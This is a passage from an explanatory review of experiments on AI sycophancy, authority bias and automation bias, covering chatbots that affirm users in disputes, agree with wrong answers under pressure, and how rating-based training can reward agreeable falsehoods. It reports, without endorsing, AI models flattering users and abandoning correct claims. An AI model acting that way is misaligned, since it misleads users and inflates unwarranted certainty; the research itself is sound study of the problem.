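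Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the consequences. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read one reply, which either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, affirmation raised participants' sense of being in the right by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 points in the real ones. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

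These effects are large, but they come from comparing approving replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who became more certain they were right may have been right.

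Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found in three experiments with 3,285 people that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The first experiment had 1,083 participants and used GPT-4o. Some people discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, some with one instructed to validate their views and some with one instructed to question them, while a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health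 care. The third, with 1,183, added Claude and Gemini.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one, which suggests that the effect on certainty depends heavily on the comparison. They also did not rate themselves more favourably relative to the average person, which conflicts with what Rathje and colleagues found after brief political conversations.

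Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a single-conversation study of interpersonal conflicts with 1,099 people. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. This does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, since the two teams measured different things, but it makes it more likely that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments depends on comparing affirmation with criticism. That comparison is relevant to someone choosing between a chatbot and a frank friend, but less so to someone who would otherwise have asked nobody.

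### One-sided content and friendly tone

The model of Batista and Griffiths implies that selective evidence produces unfounded certainty with or without flattery. Several experiments have separated the two. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots that gave facts with versions that only validated or only disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment that has not been peer-reviewed, varied both factors independently on the topic of ranked-choice voting, where voters rank the candidates. Slanted information strongly affected attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that making replies warm and human-like, or cold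 and machine-like, did not change people's judgements of who was in the right.

If content matters most, an agreeable chatbot could still do some good, as long as it mentions the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found this in the broadest experiment on the subject so far. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to split money between savings and shares, how much to give a stranger or what a company will earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or after talking to a more sycophantic version.

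The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it drew people away from that leaning. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. A conversation with the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

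Greater sycophancy removed this benefit. The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap about the same as with no conversation. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that someone leaning one way has usually overlooked the considerations on the other side, so even a minority of opposing arguments can have a large effect. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations while increasing certainty by 0.14, so at least some of the added certainty had a basis.

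This result conflicts less with the number puzzle than it first appears to. Batista and Griffiths's model assumes that every example fits the user's hypothesis, whereas 38% of the considerations in these conversations went against the user. People solving the puzzle also had only the examples the chatbot chose, while those in the decision tasks had a full description of the problem and could judge the arguments for themselves. The conflict with Cheng and colleagues probably stems more from what was compared, since Conlon and Schwardmann compared a conversation with no conversation. They point out that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from models prompted to agree or disagree.

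The experiments also do not settle whether people treat opposing information the same way when they have held a view for a long time. Participants in the decision tasks had formed their leanings only a few minutes earlier, mostly about problems they had never seen before. Someone who has been angry with a sister for a year may not give the same weight to the opposing 38%, and may well have left it out of what they told the chatbot.

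### Ratings and what they reward

People generally prefer agreeable replies when they receive them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it more often said they did so because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice.

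Pleasure is only part of the explanation. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who thinks their own view just reflects the facts will see a chatbot that repeats it as unbiased. A chatbot's agreement is not evidence of quality if it would agree regardless, but users who see only their own conversations cannot easily tell that it would.

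AI companies use people's ratings to adjust their models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that raters score highly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater gives one point to any answer that appears correct, adds half a point if the answer agrees with them, and notices a false answer three times in ten. When the rater is wrong, a true answer that contradicts them gets 1 point, while a false answer that agrees gets 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 points on average, so training favours the false one. The true answer would score higher only if the rater caught more than half of the false answers. The method therefore works worst on questions that raters cannot check, which are also the questions on which users most need help.

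However, training on ratings does not necessarily make models ever more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, they found that the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model and that newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. Approval seems to rise with agreement until a model is about as agreeable as existing products, and then stop rising. If so, ratings would give companies no reason to make their models either more or less sycophantic.

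That level depends on the test. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on two-option opinion questions where the user had stated a view. A neutral model would match the user half the time, but GPT-5.4-mini did so 72% to 80% of the time with no special instructions. Adas and colleagues found a much weaker effect using different models and simple yes-or-no questions. On factual questions, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. The model ended up with the right answer 60% of the time by default, 82% when instructed to put accuracy before agreement and 9% when instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

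In a further experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. The accuracy-first version received lower average ratings than the default for trust (3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41), both on five-point scales. The prompts changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. People changed their opinions about equally often with either version, and the average change in confidence did not differ reliably. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the default, although this result was less secure after correcting for the number of tests.

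Another 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written. An automated grader rated the final emails equally good with every version. All the versions also scored between 53% and 54% on a broad knowledge test in which no user expressed a view. Their accuracy differed only when someone disagreed with them, so standard tests would not have revealed the difference.

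## Authority bias and the standing of the source

People may believe an answer because it agrees with them or because of who or what gave it. Authority bias means trusting a source more than its record warrants. To show that people have this bias towards AI systems, researchers need to know both how much people trust an AI's answers and how much trust those answers deserve, but many experiments measure only how much people trust them.

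### Obeying and believing

The best-known experiment on authority is about obedience, which differs from belief. A soldier can carry out an order he thinks is foolish, and a patient can believe a doctor's advice without following it.

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they thought was a study of memory and learning at Yale University. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat told each of them to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The shocks were fake, and the man was an accomplice who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts.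 Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students, and none of them predicted that more than 3% would go that far.

Psychologists still disagree about why so many did. Milgram later proposed that people under an authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out someone else's wishes without feeling fully responsible. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter as a representative of science. They point out that only the last of the four replies was a clear order, and that participants refused to continue nearly every time they heard it. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram's explanation. They respond that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the last reply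 also contradicted an earlier assurance that participants could withdraw at any time. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* reports an experiment in which participants were told to kill insects and had to decide whether to obey. The results fit both explanations.

Milgram's result bears only indirectly on belief. Participants rated the last shocks at 13.4 on average on a 14-point scale of painfulness, so the experimenter's standing had not convinced them that the shocks were mild. The experimenter assured those who asked that the shocks caused no permanent damage, but Milgram's main measure, the highest switch each man pressed, does not distinguish those who believed this from those who doubted it and carried on. Defying the experimenter was also awkward in a way that doubting a chatbot is not. In an analysis of Milgram's variations of the experiment, cited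 by Grzyb and Dolinski, an average of 11% of participants went to the end when they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% when they could not.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, studied belief by having participants read articles that took positions on various issues. One of these issues, according to a Macmillan textbook, was antihistamine drugs. Participants initially discounted articles from untrustworthy sources. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a summary of the data, reports that people were more likely to adopt the author's view if the author was an expert, but that the source's credibility no longer mattered four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the initial scepticism faded because people had come to separate what they had read from where they had read it.

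Believing the expert more at first was not necessarily a bias, since experts are more often right. The later result is harder to defend, because if an article from a poor source deserved little weight when it was read, it deserved no more a month later unless the reader had learned something new.

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a discredited message. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, describe it as notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate. Two sources can become equally persuasive over time because the more credible one loses influence, so a finding that credibility no longer matters doesn't establish the effect. The psychologist Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that the effect occurred when people focused on a message's arguments and the source was an afterthought. If that is right, a label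 identifying a text as AI-generated might have little lasting effect on readers who focused on its arguments, though none of these studies tested AI labels.

### When deference is justified

Philosophers use the term "epistemic authority" for someone who is in a much better position than you to know about a subject. They disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once you have found one. According to preemptionism, a view associated with Linda Zagzebski, the authority's judgement should replace your reasons, while according to the total evidence view it is one more reason, often a weighty one, to consider with the rest. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to AI systems.

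The case for preemptionism rests on track records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right 90% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, that a reader working alone is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI is right on 27 of those. A reader who always follows the AI is right 90% of the time, while one who keeps their own view in half of the disagreements is right only 80% of the time. Defenders of preemptionism conclude that readers are less accurate when they defer only some of the time.

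However, a reader who weighs the AI's answer correctly should still accept it every time. By the odds calculation, they should be about 95% sure of the AI's answer when the two agree and 79% sure when they disagree. The two views differ only when the reader has exceptionally good evidence on a particular question, such as a document the AI has not seen. If readers with such a document are right 95% of the time, they should overrule the AI on those questions, which will raise their accuracy there by five percentage points.

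That gain depends on people recognising when their own evidence is that good. If readers who feel 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, overruling the AI lowers their accuracy by ten percentage points. The total evidence view is therefore the better standard for someone who weighs everything correctly, but a person who tends to overrate their own reasons may do better with the cruder rule.

Lange objects to preemptionism partly because an AI may lack information that the user has, but its good record leads the user to assume that it has taken everything into account. He also argues that AI systems do not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might, so users have fewer signs that something is wrong. And if a system gives only a verdict, users who abandon their own reasons have nothing to replace them with. These last two objections apply better to a system that classifies X-rays than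 to a chatbot, which can express doubt and will give reasons on request, whether or not those reasons reflect how it arrived at the answer.

In Lange's version of the total evidence view, users should defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage. They should hold back if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Without such a warning sign, this advice is very close to preemptionism. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard, although some rigorously tested medical imaging systems come close. The limit to proven fields is a problem for general-purpose chatbots, because people ask them about almost anything.

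Lange suggests that users who think the AI has missed something can tell it so and ask for a new assessment. With a chatbot, the result can be hard to interpret. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 models with stock objections such as "That's baseless". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, although 85% of replies included an apology, praise for the user or some other form of siding with the user. The share of abandoned claims ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Since a bare objection was sometimes enough to make a model drop its claim, a retreat is weak evidence that the user was right. Alnasser and colleagues did not judge which replies were appropriate, so their figures don't show how often a model was right to keep its claim.

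### How much weight people give to algorithms

People often rely on an algorithm's advice more than on other people's, but less than they should. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their estimates after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that this was the average estimate of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged the estimates.

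Logg and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

When people estimated a person's weight, they moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if it came from "an algorithm" and 30% if it came from people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. Logg and colleagues found similar differences when people forecast positions in the music charts (37% against 21%) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). When they asked 119 researchers to predict the result about strangers, the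 researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight, so the preference alone does not amount to authority bias. In a further experiment, 671 people knew that the human advice came from one person chosen at random from a group of 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's.

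The preference was also weaker when the alternative was a person's own judgement. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about airline passenger numbers. When choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when choosing between the model and themselves. People were about equally confident in the model in both cases but had more confidence in themselves than in another participant, so the drop seems to reflect a high opinion of themselves rather than a low opinion of the model.

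Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 people recruited online. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a given date. The professionals were more resistant to advice, giving little weight to any source. With human advice, the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, but with the algorithm's advice the professionals did worse than the amateurs. Three events are too few to show how much discounting advice would reduce accuracy in general, especially since the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

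A clinical trial in Copenhagen suggests that professionals also neglect algorithms in real work. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Hildt, 2025) describes how an AI system analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a cardiac arrest. It recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. No one studied why, but Hildt suggests that the dispatchers may have lacked training or trust in the system, which did not explain its alerts, or may have been put off by its many false alarms. If false alarms were the cause, some of the dispatchers' caution was reasonable.

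#### After an algorithm makes a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) are usually credited with the finding that people distrust algorithms, known as algorithm aversion. As Logg and colleagues describe those experiments, participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own or another person's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, they became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than a person. They were more tolerant of human mistakes, including their own. But participants who had not seen either perform preferred the algorithm or had no preference. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers often cite the work as if it had shown a general dislike of algorithms.

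Losing some confidence in a source after an error is reasonable, but that applies equally to a human forecaster, so it does not explain why people judged the algorithm more harshly. People also do not always react this way. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, cited by Logg and colleagues, people continued to prefer a computer's advice after it had made mistakes.

Logg and colleagues studied people who had no feedback, and they point out that many real decisions are like this because the outcome arrives years later or never. Chatbot users probably get partial feedback. They will notice mistakes on subjects they know well and miss them on others, so a chatbot's authority may last longest on the subjects users are least able to judge.

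### Label, style or record

Readers can evaluate the sentences in an LLM's answer for themselves, so its source may matter less than that of a bare number, which gives them little else to judge. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 505 Americans. After a brief introduction to fallacies, each participant rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional or generalising from too few cases. Each participant saw either one source label, repeated on every comment, or no labels. People had written all the comments with help from an AI, regardless of the label.

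| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to that average. Participants also reported more trust in the commenter when the comment was labeled "human" or "human with AI assistance".

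Ratings under the AI label were close to those with no label, but they rose by nearly a full point under the human labels, so the difference does not look like prejudice against AI. Nothing justified the extra credit, since a fallacy is equally wrong whoever commits it and an anonymous commenter has no record to rely on. Giving unearned credit to a source resembles authority bias, though here it favoured people over the machine, and being human is hardly a sign of expertise. Participants with human labels also finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28, which Nahar and colleagues interpret as a sign of less careful thought. It is odd that an explicit human label had such a large effect, because most people who see an unlabelled comment under a news story would presumably assume that a person wrote it. The instructions drew attention to the labels, which may have exaggerated their influence.

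Style as well as a label can suggest where a text came from, because AI systems, professionals and people on internet forums tend to write differently. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the label and the style separately. For each of eight personal-finance problems, they wrote three versions of the advice with the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the expert version was structured around principles, and the forum version was informal and drew on personal experience. The 285 participants saw correct labels, no labels or swapped labels, and rated each piece of advice in ten ways.

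Overall, participants rated the expert style above the AI style on nine of the ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Without labels, they still rated the expert style higher on eight, including how much they would trust the advice and how likely they would be to rely on it. Correct labels added little to this advantage, but swapped labels made some difference. Participants rated the AI version as a better fit for the person's situation, and as better overall, when it carried a label other than "AI" (0.42 standard deviations on both measures). Ratings of the expert version changed comparatively little with the label.

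The measure closest to authority was how knowledgeable the source seemed. Without labels, participants rated the forum style 0.35 standard deviations lower than the AI style on this measure, but did not rate the expert style reliably higher. So analytical prose may be enough to make a source seem knowledgeable, even if people would rather follow advice in a different style. Kapadia and colleagues changed tone, structure and framing together, so their results can't show which mattered. Participants also rated advice for fictional people and had no money at stake.

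Kapadia and colleagues found that differences between the styles were clearest when the advice carried an AI label. They suggest that people examine advice more closely if they think it came from an AI, and defer more if they think it came from an expert. The analysis was descriptive and the groups were small, but the idea fits the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which participants who saw human labels took less time. It also means an AI label might improve people's judgement without lowering their opinion of good advice.

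#### Conflicting results

Logg and colleagues found that the word "algorithm" increased people's reliance on advice, but the 2026 experiments found no such increase with the word "AI". One possible explanation is that the tasks differed. Nahar and colleagues note that people often rate writing and news lower when they know an AI was involved, but may prefer AI for decisions where they consider it more capable. Estimating a weight, unlike commenting on the news, has a correct answer that a calculation might plausibly reach.

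This explanation is incomplete, because Logg and colleagues found the preference for algorithms even in predictions about romantic attraction. They also cite a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga in which people working on logic problems agreed with the same argument more often when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human. That task was closer to judging fallacies than to guessing weights, yet people favored the machine. The term "expert system" implies expertise, unlike "AI", and people's experience of computers has changed a great deal since 1998. None of these experiments varied the wording, the task and the date together, so it is unclear which matters most.

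The preference for algorithmic advice also depends on who the human adviser is. In the experiments of Logg and colleagues, the human advice came mostly from other participants or from forecasters in a tournament. The preference may reverse when the human is a recognised expert. They cite a 2006 study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often if it came from a doctor than from a computer. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, however, it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, perhaps because three rounds of detailed argument gave them more to judge than a single recommendation does.

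A source deserves authority only if it has a good record, and labels and styles help a reader only as far as they indicate that record. They are poor guides to an LLM's record because the label "AI" covers systems of very different quality, and a model can write in the same confident, analytical style whether its answer is right or wrong. Publishing accuracy figures would help, but people might not give them enough weight. The participants who knew that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 estimates still moved only a third of the way towards it.

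Even when people underweight an algorithm's advice on average, authority bias can still affect particular people or answers to particular questions. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues which found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe, regardless of the stakes. People who trust every AI judgement in this way aren't adjusting their trust to each system's record, so they will trust weaker systems too much, even if the best systems deserve their trust.

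## Automation bias and the loss of checking

A person can have a realistic view of a machine's reliability, or even underrate it, and still repeat its mistakes because they have stopped checking other information. Psychologists first studied this problem in aircraft cockpits. By the 1990s, computers were calculating routes, detecting faults and flying the plane, partly because investigators had attributed so many accidents to human error. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked together on research for NASA, suspected that these computers would lead pilots to make new kinds of error. Pilots might miss problems that the computer did not flag (omission errors) or follow its wrong instructions (commission errors).

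### The same events with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how many omissions an automated aid causes by comparing people who had one with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to watch several gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

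Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

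In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed, where students with it got about 6 fewer right. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where it worked. At those rates, the aid would have lowered the total number of correct responses if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events, though people would presumably then have watched the gauges more closely.

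Students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. They also knew that the gauges were never wrong, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. This is good evidence that automation bias can occur without authority bias.

Students' errors were still related to their beliefs about the aid. The more often they thought it had given wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. (*Automation* states the reverse in its text, apparently by mistake.) Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had just done.

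### Making someone responsible

If people check less because they feel the machine is responsible, making them responsible again should lead them to check more. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did not find this effect in professional pilots. They had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but this does not show that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may both feel more responsible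 and check more.

In another experiment in *Automation*, students working in pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. There were 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs as pilot and co-pilot, with both responsible for spotting events. The co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve as well, which may have taken up much of their attention. Skitka also cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. A rule that a human must review a machine's output can fail in a similar way if the reviewer assumes that the machine has already done the work, while its designers leave that work to the reviewer.

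### Attention and the cost of checking

Aviation researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor a machine less closely than they should because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks at the same time. If they check the machine's work less often and nothing goes wrong, the habit grows stronger. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

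To say that someone checks too little, we need to know how much checking would be right. A check is worth making if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the probability that the machine's answer is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check would reveal and correct the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the verification cost, the time and effort needed to check.

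Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI is wrong 10% of the time, that a check catches 80% of its errors and that a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes. A check then saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, a check saves about half a minute. People therefore have good reason to check a more accurate AI less, but they will then catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. A heavy workload makes checking harder to justify, because it takes time from other work.

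The effort needed to check an LLM's answer has little to do with how easy the answer was to get. A user can check the solution to a simple equation in seconds by substituting it into the equation. But checking a summary of a long contract for missing clauses means reading the contract, which is the work the user hoped to avoid. Users also don't know how likely the AI is to be wrong on a particular question, and they may underestimate that risk if it has been right on easy ones.

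#### Omissions after a careful look

An omission error can happen even if the person did check. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" for this reason. The term suggests that the remedy is training or a change of procedure, but omission errors with alerting systems can have other causes.

One possible cause is that the absence of an alert is itself evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doctor examines an unclear patch on a scan and puts the chance of cancer at 30%. The software flags 90% of cancers and 20% of harmless patches, and it has not flagged this one. A harmless patch is eight times as likely as a cancerous one to go unflagged, so the doctor should lower the estimate to about 5%. If the patch turns out to be cancer, this will look like an omission error, although the doctor examined it carefully and reasoned correctly. In Skitka's experiments, by contrast,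 the gauges were always right, so anyone who had looked at them should have disregarded the aid's failure to announce an event.

### Radiologists with a simulated AI

Medical images are a harder test because the contrary evidence is open to interpretation. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image is. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers.

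Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports how often radiologists chose the correct mammogram category after seeing an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion.

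The order of the images made the suggestions seem trustworthy. The first 10 mammograms all came with the correct category, and the wrong suggestions appeared only among the other 40 (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Someone who began with no idea how reliable the AI was could reasonably have estimated its accuracy at about 92% after those first 10. Inexperienced radiologists also had better reason to defer than experienced ones, because their own reading of an image is weaker evidence. We would therefore expect their accuracy to fall more even if everyone weighed the suggestions correctly.

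The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones but included no unaided readings of the same images, so it can't show how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions misleading people and how much from right suggestions helping them. Accuracy fell so much among very experienced radiologists that some probably gave up judgements they would have got right alone, but we don't know how many.

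### A chatbot with hidden errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people who worked without AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

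People with access to AI could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of problems people got right in the first experiment (359 participants) and the third (450 participants). The figures with a chatbot include problems on which people chose not to consult it.

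| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment for accuracy or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot that was right raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and one that was wrong lowered it by about 14 (rounded to 15 in the abstract). People consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

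The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. If having a chatbot made no difference to the problems on which people did not consult it, the whole 14-point fall came from the 53% on which they did, where the fall was therefore about 27 points. This means that about one time in four, people who consulted a wrong chatbot missed a problem they would otherwise have got right. Most of those who gave its wrong answer would probably have been wrong without it.

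Since the chatbot was right on about half of the problems, people using it averaged about 51% accuracy, slightly better than the 46% people achieved on their own. The improvement was probably because people often recognised a right answer that they would not have found themselves.

Access to the chatbot also increased people's confidence, from 65% to 77%. Their accuracy rose by only about half as much, so part of the increase in confidence was unwarranted. People who got more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after each problem, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

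#### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when people worked without the chatbot. It did not increase chatbot use, which was 50% of problems with the limit and 54% without it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Time pressure therefore made people less accurate overall but did not noticeably increase the effect of wrong answers.

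In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants, and accepted its right answers slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more distrustful of the chatbot in general.

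However, the table shows that payment and feedback helped people even more when they had no chatbot. As a result, the gap between working alone and working with a wrong chatbot grew from about 12 points to about 19. The chatbot also no longer helped on average, as people got 63% right with it and 64% without it. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so we cannot tell which mattered more. Feedback may have worked partly by showing people that the chatbot made mistakes.

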